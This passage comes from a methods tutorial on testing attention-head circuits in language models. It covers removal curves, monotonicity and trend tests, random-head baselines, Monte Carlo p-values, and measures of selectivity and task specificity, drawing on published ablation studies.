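The downward share, which takes the size of each fall into account, is the sum of the falls in the curve divided by the sum of the rises and falls. Starting from zero harm in the intact model, the invented curve rises by 0.60 and 0.35, falls by 0.05, then rises by 0.70 and 0.15, so its downward share is 0.05/1.85, or 2.7%. Downward shares are comparable only between curves with the same doses and similar numbers of prompts. A finer grid adds steps, and noise makes some of them fall even if the true curve is flat or rising.

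Another approach is to measure how far the curve is from the nearest monotone one. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing series with the smallest total squared distance from the data. The usual algorithm moves along the curve and, when a point is lower than the one before, replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the preceding point, the algorithm averages that point in too. In the invented series, it pools 0.95 and 0.90 at 0.925 and leaves the other three points unchanged. The root-mean-square distance between the data and the fit is 0.016 logits.

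The flat stretch in the fit comes from the method. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017), which covers dose-response studies in fields such as medicine and toxicology, notes that isotonic regression returns the data unchanged if nothing is out of order and produces flat stretches where something is. It proposes a modified fit, arguing that a strictly increasing curve is more realistic in such studies. That argument is weaker for attention heads, since ablating another head may well do no further harm. But a researcher who sees a plateau in an isotonic fit should check whether the raw curve has one.

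Here is how the measures respond to the deeper dip:

| Measure | Harm of 0.90 at four heads | Harm of 0.61 at four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Downward share | 2.7% | 14.0% |
| Largest drop | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Root-mean-square distance from isotonic fit | 0.016 | 0.108 |

The largest drop is the easiest measure to interpret because it is in the units of the score and identifies particular heads. The downward share is also useful when there are several small dips. A rank correlation is fine as a short description of the curve, but it can be high even when the curve has dips, so it is not strict enough to test monotonicity.

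### Tests for an ordered trend

Researchers can also use Page's test, a significance test for ordered conditions, with each prompt as a separate block. They rank the harms across doses within each prompt, multiply each rank by the position of its dose in the order, and add the products over all doses and prompts. The total, L, is large when higher doses tend to do more harm. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) uses the test with datasets as the blocks and successive versions of a model in place of doses. It computes an exact p-value by going through every reordering of the version labels within each dataset.

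With five doses, L for one prompt averages 45 if the order is random and reaches 55 if harm rises at every step. A prompt with the invented series scores 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×4 + 5×5 = 54. If 100 prompts all had this curve, the total would be 5,400 out of a possible 5,500. The test would strongly reject the hypothesis of no trend, even though harm dips at four heads on every prompt.

Other trend tests share this limitation. *Testing for trends in online experiments* (2026) used simulated experiments to compare a test based on an isotonic fit with one based on a straight line. When there was no trend, both gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. The isotonic test was slightly better at detecting curved trends, but it was harder to implement and gave no simple estimate of the trend's size. For a removal curve, either test can establish that harm depends on dose, but not that harm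 never falls as the dose rises, because the alternative to "no trend" includes curves with real dips.

### Area under the removal curve

The area under the removal curve measures how much harm removing the circuit's heads causes across all doses. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them. For the invented series, the area from zero to 16 heads is 21.3, and dividing by 16 gives an average harm of 1.33 logits.

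This number depends heavily on the horizontal axis. The interval from 8 to 16 heads is half the range and accounts for 63% of the area. If the researcher plots the doses on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 16, each interval has the same width, the last one accounts for 36% of the area, and the average harm is 1.16. A logarithmic axis gives more weight to the low doses, where a circuit test is most informative. The researcher should choose the axis in advance and report it.

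MIB includes two area measures for circuits. They run in the opposite direction from a removal curve, because they keep the circuit and ablate everything else. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. If Cₚ is the circuit that keeps a proportion p of the model's connections, the two measures are

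CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₚ) dp and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₚ)| dp.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components which improve performance. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the error score quoted earlier, penalises any departure from the full model, even when the circuit outperforms it, and its best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues approximate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections.

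The large sizes also dominate these areas, because the interval from 50% to 100% is half the range. A ranking that recovered nothing until every connection was restored would still have a CMD of only about 0.75, because the trapezoidal rule draws a straight line from 0 to 1 across that last interval. Random circuits in MIB scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so a score of 0.7 is about as bad as chance.

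As with these measures, dividing harm by m(N) − m(∅) makes removal curves from different tasks easier to compare. The area should be signed rather than absolute because a dose-response test is for harm in one direction, so any dose at which removal improves the score should reduce the area.

However, the area under a dose-response curve does not measure monotonicity. Lowering the dip in the invented series from 0.90 to 0.61 reduces the average harm only from 1.33 to 1.28. A curve that jumped to 1.33 at the first head and stayed there would have nearly the same area as one that climbed slowly.

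### Whether a dip is real

The harm measurements on a removal curve depend on each other. The set of eight heads contains the set of four, so the effect of removing the first four is part of the harm at both doses. This makes rising curves more common by chance than standard p-values account for. If each further removal were equally likely to raise or lower harm, regardless of the earlier ones, harm at five doses would rise at all four steps one time in 16. Five independent values would fall into ascending order only one time in 120. A p-value from shuffling the doses therefore overstates the evidence for a trend. Page's test has the same problem, because it assumes that all orders are equally likely within a prompt when there is no trend.

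Prompts are a better unit for measuring uncertainty. In a bootstrap over prompts, the researcher resamples the prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's scores at all doses together, and recalculates the whole curve. Repeating this many times shows how much each statistic varies. Huang used 2,000 resamples for the intervals on ablation effects. The bootstrap needs no further model runs if the researcher has saved each prompt's score at each dose. When many prompts are variants of one sentence, the researcher should resample the sentences and keep their variants together.

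*Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) notes that the standard bootstrap can behave erratically for isotonic regression when the estimate converges slowly. A removal curve is an easier case because it has a few fixed doses with many prompts at each, but the bootstrap can still be unreliable where the true curve is flat. The distance from the isotonic fit also cannot be negative, so noise alone pushes it above zero. It is simpler to bootstrap the difference in harm between neighbouring doses.

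If the researcher measured the dip of 0.05 between two heads and four on 100 prompts, and harm varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 at both doses, each point has a 95% interval of about ±0.10. The two intervals overlap, but the dip could still be more than noise. Because both points come from the same prompts, the test depends on how much the drop in harm varies from one prompt to the next.

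If the drop has a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts, its standard error is 0.04 and its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. The dip could easily be noise, and if its true size were 0.05, the researcher would need about 250 prompts to rule that out. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07 and the dip is real. The curve and its error bars look the same in both cases.

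A real dip may still be too small to matter, so the researcher should set a tolerance before seeing the curve. If the tolerance is 5% of the final harm, or 0.0875 logits, the dip in the precise experiment is real but acceptable. The noisy experiment is inconclusive because it cannot rule out a drop of 0.13 logits. If the test required only that harm never fall by more than measurement error, noisier experiments would pass more easily. Requiring the experiment to rule out drops larger than the tolerance removes that advantage. The researcher noticed this dip because it was the largest of five steps, so 99% intervals would be fairer, but they lead to the same conclusions here.

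The bootstrap resamples only the prompts. It keeps the heads and their order fixed, so it does not show how the results would change if the discovery prompts had produced a different ranking.

### Rising harm under random removal

Removing random heads can also produce a monotone curve. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), a reasoning model with 1,920 heads solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems when intact. Removing 256 random heads reduced accuracy to 52.7%, and removing 512 reduced it to 37%. The Spearman correlation between dose and harm is therefore 1, even though these heads had no proposed role. The study targeted receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Removing the same numbers of these reduced accuracy to 48.8% and 28%. Harm rises with dose in both cases, so only the gap between the two curves bears on whether receiver heads are special.

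Removing more heads from a group can do more harm, yet still less than removing the same number of random heads. Pinier and colleagues identified a group they call novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that occurs only once in a pattern. Removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 8 points, from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads lowered median accuracy by more than 21 points, to below 50%. The invented series has no random baseline, so its 1.75 logits of harm from removing 16 heads could be a large effect or an ordinary one, depending on how much harm removing 16 random heads would do.

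## Building the random-head baseline

The harm from ablating random heads depends on the pool they are drawn from, and each pool rules out a different explanation for the circuit's effect.

### Uniform draws and general damage

The simplest control is to ablate random sets of k heads from the whole model, using the same replacement value and held-out prompts as for the circuit. If ablating the circuit does more harm than ablating almost all of these sets, its effect is more than the general damage from losing k heads.

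A circuit can easily beat a random baseline. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits, made of connections instead of heads, with 100 random sets of the same size. All 75 ranked at the 100th percentile. They may all be good circuits, but the comparison couldn't be used to rank them against each other.

The random draws should exclude the circuit's own heads. Huang drew sets of five from all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so about one set in six contained at least one of the five circuit heads being tested. This overlap raises the baseline slightly and makes the test a little harder to pass. It matters more for larger circuits. A set of 26 heads drawn from all 144 would include four or five of the 26 IOI heads on average.

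Random sets can also contain heads that the task depends on. When Pinier and colleagues removed 800 random heads from Llama-3.1-70B, they would have removed, on average, about 20 of the 125 heads whose removal alone brought accuracy below chance. This may be why removing 800 novelty heads did less harm than removing 800 random ones. A set that does less harm than a random one may do so because it excludes the most important heads.

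### Layer-matched draws and depth

Ablating a head in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, while ablating one in the last layer has almost no later computation to disrupt. Ablating a circuit in the early layers could therefore have a larger effect than ablating uniformly drawn heads just because of the circuit's position. The layer-matched baseline rules this out by drawing the same number of random heads from each layer as the circuit has there.

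Each of Huang's layer-matched draws replaced the three selected heads in layer 0 with three of the nine others in that layer. Huang drew these three together so that they were always different heads. Layers 1 and 11 had one selected head each, which the draw replaced with one of the 11 others in the same layer.

The table shows average harm in nats on the copying task, with the 5th to 95th percentile range of 1,000 draws in brackets.

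| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

No uniform or layer-matched draw reached the selected heads' average in either model. Layer matching raised the controls' average in GPT-2 small and lowered it in DistilGPT2, so a researcher cannot assume that uniform draws make the test too easy or too hard.

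These figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang had already measured each head alone and built every control by averaging five of those measurements, which required no further model runs. Huang never ablated five heads together, so the comparison does not test a dose of five. If the selected heads' effects were additive, removing all five would cause 2.06 nats of harm, but the actual harm could be much lower or higher.

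The selected heads were also almost certain to beat the random heads, because they were the top five in a ranking that barely changed on the held-out prompts. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the effects replicate. A dose-response test has to ablate all the heads in each random set together at each dose.

### Ablating every head in the circuit's layers

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablates sets of heads jointly. It compares ablating the circuit with two other ablations. The first removes a matched-random set, which has the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit but shares none with it. This tests whether any few heads in those layers would have done as much damage. The second, which the paper calls an upper bound, removes every head in those layers. This tests whether the layers matter as a whole while the circuit's heads make little difference.

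One experiment used a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. The proposed circuit was four of the 16 heads in layer 0.

| Heads ablated | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four circuit heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

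The four circuit heads account for 97% of the fall in accuracy from ablating the whole layer. The other 12 heads contribute almost nothing to the recall task, but ablating them greatly worsens the model's predictions on ordinary text.

"Upper bound" is a slightly misleading name because, if the layers contain opposing heads, ablating every head could do less harm than ablating only the circuit. The comparison is still useful and takes only one extra run.

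Layer matching can also make the test too strict, because the other heads in a layer may do similar work. In OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, ablating a four-head copying circuit reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, while ablating the matched-random set reduced it to 1.30%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* attributes the second drop to other copying-related heads in the same layers.

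A different problem arises in the first layer, where removing random heads can also be very damaging. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated five layer-0 heads in OLMo 1B on a task of continuing ordered sequences, such as days of the week. Accuracy fell by 81 percentage points, compared with an average of 57.5 points for ten layer-matched random sets, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The chosen heads' effect was only 1.3 standard deviations above the control average. These heads may still matter more for the task than others in the layer, but this baseline is too noisy to show it.

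### Matching on type, attention and damage

If a circuit includes MLP blocks, its controls should too, in the same proportion. Otherwise the comparison may only show that one type of component matters more than another. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gave each component type its own size-matched control because the lesions ranged from 3.8 million weights in one type to 103.5 million in another. Disabling the smallest group, which helps determine where heads attend, cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions of the same size left it at 27.3.

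A random baseline that matches only the number of removed components may remove them at different depths. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which combines them with another type of layer, and compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers. Average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 66 times higher after random removal. But some of the five random draws included critical early layers, which may explain much of the gap.

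For a circuit made only of heads, the researcher can match the random heads to the circuit's heads by what they do. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) built each control set by replacing every selected head with another from the same layer that attended to names and wrote to the final position about as strongly. In a model with 160 million parameters, intervening on the selected heads changed the margin between two names by 1.092, while intervening on 200 matched sets produced changes from −0.023 to 0.056. So attending to names and writing strongly were not enough to produce the effect. This control is useful when the claim concerns a particular computation, because uniform and layer-matched draws consist mostly of heads that do something else.

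Another option is to use the lowest-ranked heads, as Yang and colleagues did within each layer. This shows that the ranking separates important heads from unimportant ones, but it gives one control set instead of a distribution. It also biases the test towards finding selectivity. If the heads are ranked by individual effect, the researcher has picked controls whose removal does little harm or even improves the score. Ordinary heads from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

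A damage-matched control uses random sets of heads whose ablation harms the model in general as much as ablating the circuit does. The researcher could measure how much ablating the circuit raises the loss on ordinary text, find random sets that raise it equally, and then compare harm on the target task. The match has to be on ordinary text because matching on the target task would make the circuit and the controls do equal harm there by construction. The four control heads in the codeword experiment happened to come close to matching the circuit. Ablating them raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.096, compared with 0.117 for the circuit, without lowering recall.

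Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared selected heads with sets meant to cause general damage. They studied heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They stopped each set of heads from attending to the image and measured the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall when the image was unrelated to the question. The selected heads scored 0.125. The comparison sets, which included whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads, scored at most 0.025.

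Blocking those sets' attention could do real damage. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked their attention to text, the probability of the right answer on a text-only question fell by 0.23 to 0.78. This is not an exact damage match, because the main test blocked attention to the image. Even so, the result makes general fragility a poor explanation for the selected heads' effect.

### Fresh sets and nested random orders

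At each dose, the researcher can draw new random sets of heads or extend the sets from the previous dose. Pinier and colleagues extended the sets, shuffling all of the model's heads five times and removing them in each shuffled order.

Nested orders need no more runs than fresh sets, and each one gives a complete removal curve. The researcher can calculate the downward share or area of every random curve and compare it with the circuit's, whereas fresh sets give only a separate distribution at each dose. However, one very damaging head early in an order raises the harm at all later doses. This can distort the whole baseline when there are only five orders but matters little with a hundred, so nested orders are the better default.

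The researcher can match layers at every dose by going through the circuit in its removal order and replacing each head with a random one from the same layer. In the code below, `order`, `doses`, `intact` and `held_out` mean the same as in the earlier procedure.

```
repeat B times:
    pool = all heads outside the circuit, grouped by layer
    random_order = []
    for each head in order:
        pick a random head from the same layer of pool
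        move it from pool to the end of random_order
    for each k in doses:
        harm = score(ablate(model, first k heads of random_order), held_out)
        D_random[k] gains the value intact - harm
```

For a uniform baseline, the only change is to pick each replacement from the whole pool.

### Monte Carlo p-values and the number of draws

Suppose the researcher draws B random sets, and c of them do at least as much harm as the circuit. The Monte Carlo p-value is

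p = (c + 1)/(B + 1).

If the circuit were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 sets. Adding 1 counts the circuit itself. Without the 1, the p-value would be zero whenever the circuit beat every control. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), point out that a complete enumeration could never give zero, because it would include the original arrangement. They calculate that leaving out the 1 usually understates the p-value by about 1/B.

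*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for permutation tests when the random arrangements are all distinct and none is equivalent to the original. A circuit test meets these conditions only loosely, because the researcher chose the circuit for its large effects and then excluded its heads from the pool. It is safest to read p as the circuit's rank among the controls.

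The number of draws limits how small p can be:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 19 | 0.050 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

With five random draws, ablating an ordinary set of heads would do more harm than ablating any of the controls one time in six. Five draws also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If harm is normally distributed across sets, the 95% confidence interval for its true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

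The band on a removal curve should show the spread of the individual random sets, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Researchers often plot a confidence interval around the average of the controls instead, but that interval shows how precisely they know the average, and it narrows as they add draws. The circuit's effect could be well outside the interval even if removing many of the individual random sets does more harm than removing the circuit.

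Results can vary widely between random draws. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* originally reported one matched-random draw for each condition. In Pythia 1B, one of these draws raised copying accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, and follow-up ablations did not find a consistent cause. In OLMo 1B, eight extra draws all fell between 0.75% and 1.95%, so a single draw would have been adequate. A researcher can't tell which case applies without making several draws.

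Testing several circuits or doses requires even more draws. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 ways of selecting heads and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which becomes 0.57 after correction, so no result could have been significant. They therefore made 250 draws for the two strongest sets. Both sets beat every control, with a corrected p-value of 0.048. They were also 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average control, which suggests that the number of draws limited the p-value. For a removal curve, researchers can avoid most of this correction by testing the area under the curve once instead of testing every dose.

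### When no matched set exists

Layer matching fails when a circuit contains more than half of a layer's heads, because too few others remain to replace them. In an extreme case reported in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of several models to group heads whose outputs align with one another's inputs, then ablated the group that contained most of the copying heads. Wang measured copying by how much better the model predicted the second copy of a random block of tokens than the first.

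In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a layer-matched control, so Wang made up the shortfall with heads from the group itself. As a result, 222 of the control's 443 heads were also in the group. A second control used 443 heads from outside the group, without matching layers.

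| Heads ablated in Pythia-2.8B | Copying ability destroyed |
|---|---|
| The group | 97.1% |
| Layer-matched control, half of it from the group | 90.5% |
| Size-matched control from outside the group | 2.9% |

The figures for the controls are medians of five draws. The 90.5% figure does not show that the group is unselective, because that control removed half of the group. The 2.9% figure is strong evidence against general damage, since the model kept nearly all of its copying ability after losing 443 heads outside the group. But it does not rule out an effect of depth, because that control drew fewer heads from the layers where the group is concentrated. The five draws are also less informative than they seem, because only 581 heads lie outside the group and any two draws would share about three-quarters of their heads.

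The IOI circuit is close to this limit. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and six of them are among the circuit's 26. Every layer-matched control for the full circuit therefore removes the other six heads in that layer, and the draws differ only in other layers.

*Thought Anchors* handled crowded layers by filling the control with the lowest-ranked heads. If the circuit contains 60% of a layer's heads and the control also needs 60%, at least 20% must be in both. A dose-response test allows a better solution because the early doses rarely include half of a layer's heads. The researcher can use a layer-matched baseline up to the last dose at which a separate control exists, and a size-matched baseline after that. Matching on bands of neighbouring layers is a reasonable compromise for the higher doses.

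Selectivity can't be tested in some models because ablating random heads also destroys most of the behavior. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating Wang's group of 32 heads removed all of the copying ability, but ablating the layer-matched control removed 97.1% of it and ablating the size-matched control removed 63.5%. Only two heads in the layer-matched control came from Wang's group, so overlap is unlikely to explain the result. Wang suggests that the model is unusually fragile and treats the result as a caveat rather than as evidence for the group.

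### Choosing and reporting the controls

The main baseline should be layer-matched and exclude the circuit's heads, because this baseline tests for general damage and depth together. Adding a uniform baseline is useful because the gap between the two shows how much depth contributes. If the claim is about what the heads compute, the researcher should also match the random heads to the circuit's heads on where they attend and how strongly they write to the residual stream. If the circuit fills more than half of a layer, the researcher should use the size-matched baseline instead and claim only to have ruled out general damage.

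On a small model, 99 nested orders at ten doses take 990 runs, about seven times as many as ranking all the heads of GPT-2 small. On a large model, it is better to cut doses than orders. Pinier and colleagues' design of five orders at 19 doses needs about 95 runs. Nineteen orders at five doses would take the same number of runs and lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.167 to 0.05.

The researcher should fix the pool, the number of draws and the main comparison before measuring the held-out curve. The report should state whether the draws were nested, how many heads the controls shared with the circuit, and the values of c and B. At each dose, it should give the median harm, the 5th to 95th percentile range and the most harmful draw. The most harmful draw can change the conclusion. Wang ablated 24 heads from the copying group in GPT-2 small, which destroyed 13.5% of the copying ability.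 This was more than twice the 5.6% median for five layer-matched sets, but ablating one of those sets destroyed 36.1%.

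## Measuring selectivity and task specificity

A random-head baseline shows whether the circuit's heads matter more than random heads on one task (selectivity), but not whether they matter more to that task than to other tasks (task specificity). For example, ablating heads that help a model parse any English sentence could hurt performance on IOI far more than ablating random heads, but hurt performance on every other task written in English just as much.

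Papers use these terms inconsistently. Xu calls the comparison with random heads "specificity", while Li and Subramani call it "necessity" and reserve "specificity" for comparisons between tasks. In the title of Xu's paper, "pattern selectivity" means how strongly a head attends to one kind of token.

### Excess harm, harm ratio and standardised distance

Let Rₖ be the average harm from removing k random heads, and sₖ the standard deviation of that harm across random sets. Three measures compare the circuit with this baseline:

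- excess harm = D(Sₖ) − Rₖ
- harm ratio = D(Sₖ) / Rₖ
- standardised distance = (D(Sₖ) − Rₖ) / sₖ

The table below adds an invented baseline to the invented removal curve, with harm in logits.

| Heads removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit harm | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Average random harm | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of random harm | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
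| Excess harm | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Harm ratio | 30 | 19 | 9 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Standardised distance | 19.3 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 4.6 |

The circuit stands out most at one head by the ratio and at eight heads by the excess. The ratio at one head is the least reliable number in the table because its denominator is close to zero. With 20 random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the average random harm would run from about 0.006 to 0.034. Across that interval, the ratio would range from about 18 to 100, while the excess would stay between 0.57 and 0.59. The ratio would be undefined if removing random heads did no harm on average, and negative if removing them improved the score.

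The ratio falls from 30 to 2.9 because random damage accumulates with dose, while the circuit's harm grows more slowly as the model has less performance left to lose. This moves the ratio towards 1, so the fall does not mean that the larger set of heads matters less. A ratio for a two-head circuit is therefore not comparable with one for a 26-head circuit.

Excess harm has the same units as the score, so its changes are easier to interpret. It falls from 1.36 to 1.15 as the number of heads removed rises from eight to 16, because the last eight circuit heads add 0.15 logits of harm, while eight more random heads add 0.36. Those circuit heads may be no more important than random ones, or the score may have been unable to fall much further. The researcher can test these explanations by removing only those eight heads and comparing the harm with the 0.24 logits from eight random heads.

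Because the measures change so much along the curve, the researcher should report selectivity at every dose. Testing only one dose can also miss selectivity entirely. Li and Subramani ablated components of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, near the end of its training. On a multiple-choice task, ablating a circuit built from the top 10% of components did no more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. With the top 30%, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy from at least 93% to 28–30%, while ablating the random set lowered it to 38–63%.

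### Selectivity in three 1B-class models

Xu measured selectivity in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a date range with a later year ("greater-than"), continuing an ordered sequence ("successor") and recalling which city a named person lives in ("variable binding"). Xu chose heads by their attention patterns. Name movers, for example, were the heads that attended most to the indirect object relative to the subject. Xu then mean-ablated the top five heads together and compared the effect with that of ablating each of ten layer-matched random sets.

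The table gives losses of accuracy in percentage points. The ratios are Xu's, and the excess and standardised distance follow from the rounded figures.

| Model, heads and task | Circuit harm | Random harm (mean ± SD) | Excess harm | Harm ratio | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, name movers, IOI | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 17.5 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Pythia, S-inhibition heads, IOI | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 | 28.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
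| OLMo, S-inhibition heads, IOI | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Pythia, successor heads, successor | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 17.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMoE, greater-than heads, greater-than | 4.6 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 4.6 | – | 46 |

The OLMoE name movers have by far the largest ratio, mainly because removing the random sets did only half a point of harm on average. Pythia's S-inhibition heads have a larger excess and a slightly larger standardised distance. Ratios also depend heavily on the number of random draws. Xu first compared OLMo's S-inhibition heads with one random set, whose removal happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and described the ratio as infinite. With ten random sets, the ratio was 4.8.

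Standardised distance has a similar weakness when random sets barely differ from one another. OLMoE's greater-than heads are about 46 standard deviations from the baseline, yet ablating them lowers accuracy by only 4.6 points. Researchers also cannot safely convert the distance into a probability by assuming a normal distribution, because the baseline can be skewed. In Pythia's successor experiment, the random sets' effects ranged from a 1-point gain to a 73-point loss, with a mean loss of 21. In such cases, the circuit's rank among the random sets is a safer measure.

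The best main measure is excess harm, reported with the random sets' range and the p-value. A ratio can supplement it when random harm is clearly above zero, but the ratio needs more than one control. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports a "specificity ratio" of 3.2 for one head in an agent built on the language model Gemma 4 31B. Zeroing that head lowered the agent's success rate by 53.3 points, and zeroing one other head from the same layer lowered it by 16.7. With 30 trials per condition, the ratio compares 16 lost successes with five. When the study ablated each of the 32 heads in the layer, this head ranked only fourth.

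Xu finds more broadly that heads that are selective in one model may not be selective in another. For IOI, the most damaging group to ablate was the previous-token heads in Pythia (82 points), the S-inhibition heads in OLMo (32) and the name movers in OLMoE (18). No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most damaging group with a similar effect. A head's attention pattern was also a poor guide to its importance. One name mover in Pythia attended about 20 times as much to the indirect object as to the subject, but ablating the top five name movers raised accuracy by 7 points.

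Xu classifies heads as primary causes, secondary causes, correlates (heads with the expected attention pattern but little effect), interferers (heads that hurt the task) or nulls. A primary or secondary cause normally needs a harm ratio of at least 3, so the ratio's problems also affect the categories. Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so cannot say whether another training run would lead to the same groups.

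The same experiments show that selective heads are not necessarily task-specific. In OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6 points on greater-than, 58 on successor and 38 on variable binding. Each drop was larger than the one from ablating the heads chosen for that task. On IOI, ablating the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. A researcher who studied only the successor task could easily have called these heads a successor circuit.

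### Selective circuits without task specificity

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise an earlier study that located a "core linguistic region" by setting parameters to zero, without checking whether this harmed language more than other abilities. The region might have been important to everything the model does.

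Li and Subramani ran the missing comparison on six tasks and five models. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

For each task, every attention head and MLP block was scored on 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of those prompts. The circuit was then zero-ablated, and accuracy was measured on 200 other prompts.

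They repeated this with two scoring methods. Both estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its activation on a prompt that has a different answer. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, averaged over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified gradient that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.

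Taking their matched random sets as the control, they defined

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model.

The numerator of this fraction is the excess harm from removing the circuit rather than the control set. If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. Average necessity across tasks and models was 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits, so the EAP-IG circuits were much more selective.

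To measure task specificity, they compared the harm to task A from ablating its own circuit with the harm to task A from ablating the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = D_A(circuit for A) − average of D_A(circuit for B) over the other five tasks B.

The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 points for RelP. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit therefore hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit, despite the high necessity scores. The RelP gap was 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models, but between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three models. Mean ablation gave similar average gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 points for RelP.

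### Shared MLP blocks and neuron-level circuits

The gaps are low largely because the circuits overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% of its components is about 24. EAP-IG selected almost entirely MLP blocks, which made the circuits nearly the same for every task. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, so ablating them cannot reveal any task specificity.

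In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that later computation needs in any task, such as retrieving stored knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. The other three components were attention heads. One sent about three-quarters of its attention to the start-of-text token. Another attended to what each task was about, such as the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI.

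A test that removes only attention heads avoids the shared MLP blocks, so these gaps may understate the task specificity of a head circuit. But Li and Subramani also excluded shared components by ablating, for each pair of tasks, only the components in one circuit and not the other. These ablations usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when they ablated its exclusive components, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

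Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific, with average gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. Two tasks can depend on different neurons in the same block, so ablating the whole block harms both. However, the selected neurons varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Under EAP-IG, the task's circuit contained a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for a given prompt, compared with 88.6% of the selected components for the coarser circuits. Ablating IOI's neuron circuit also left IOI accuracy unchanged.

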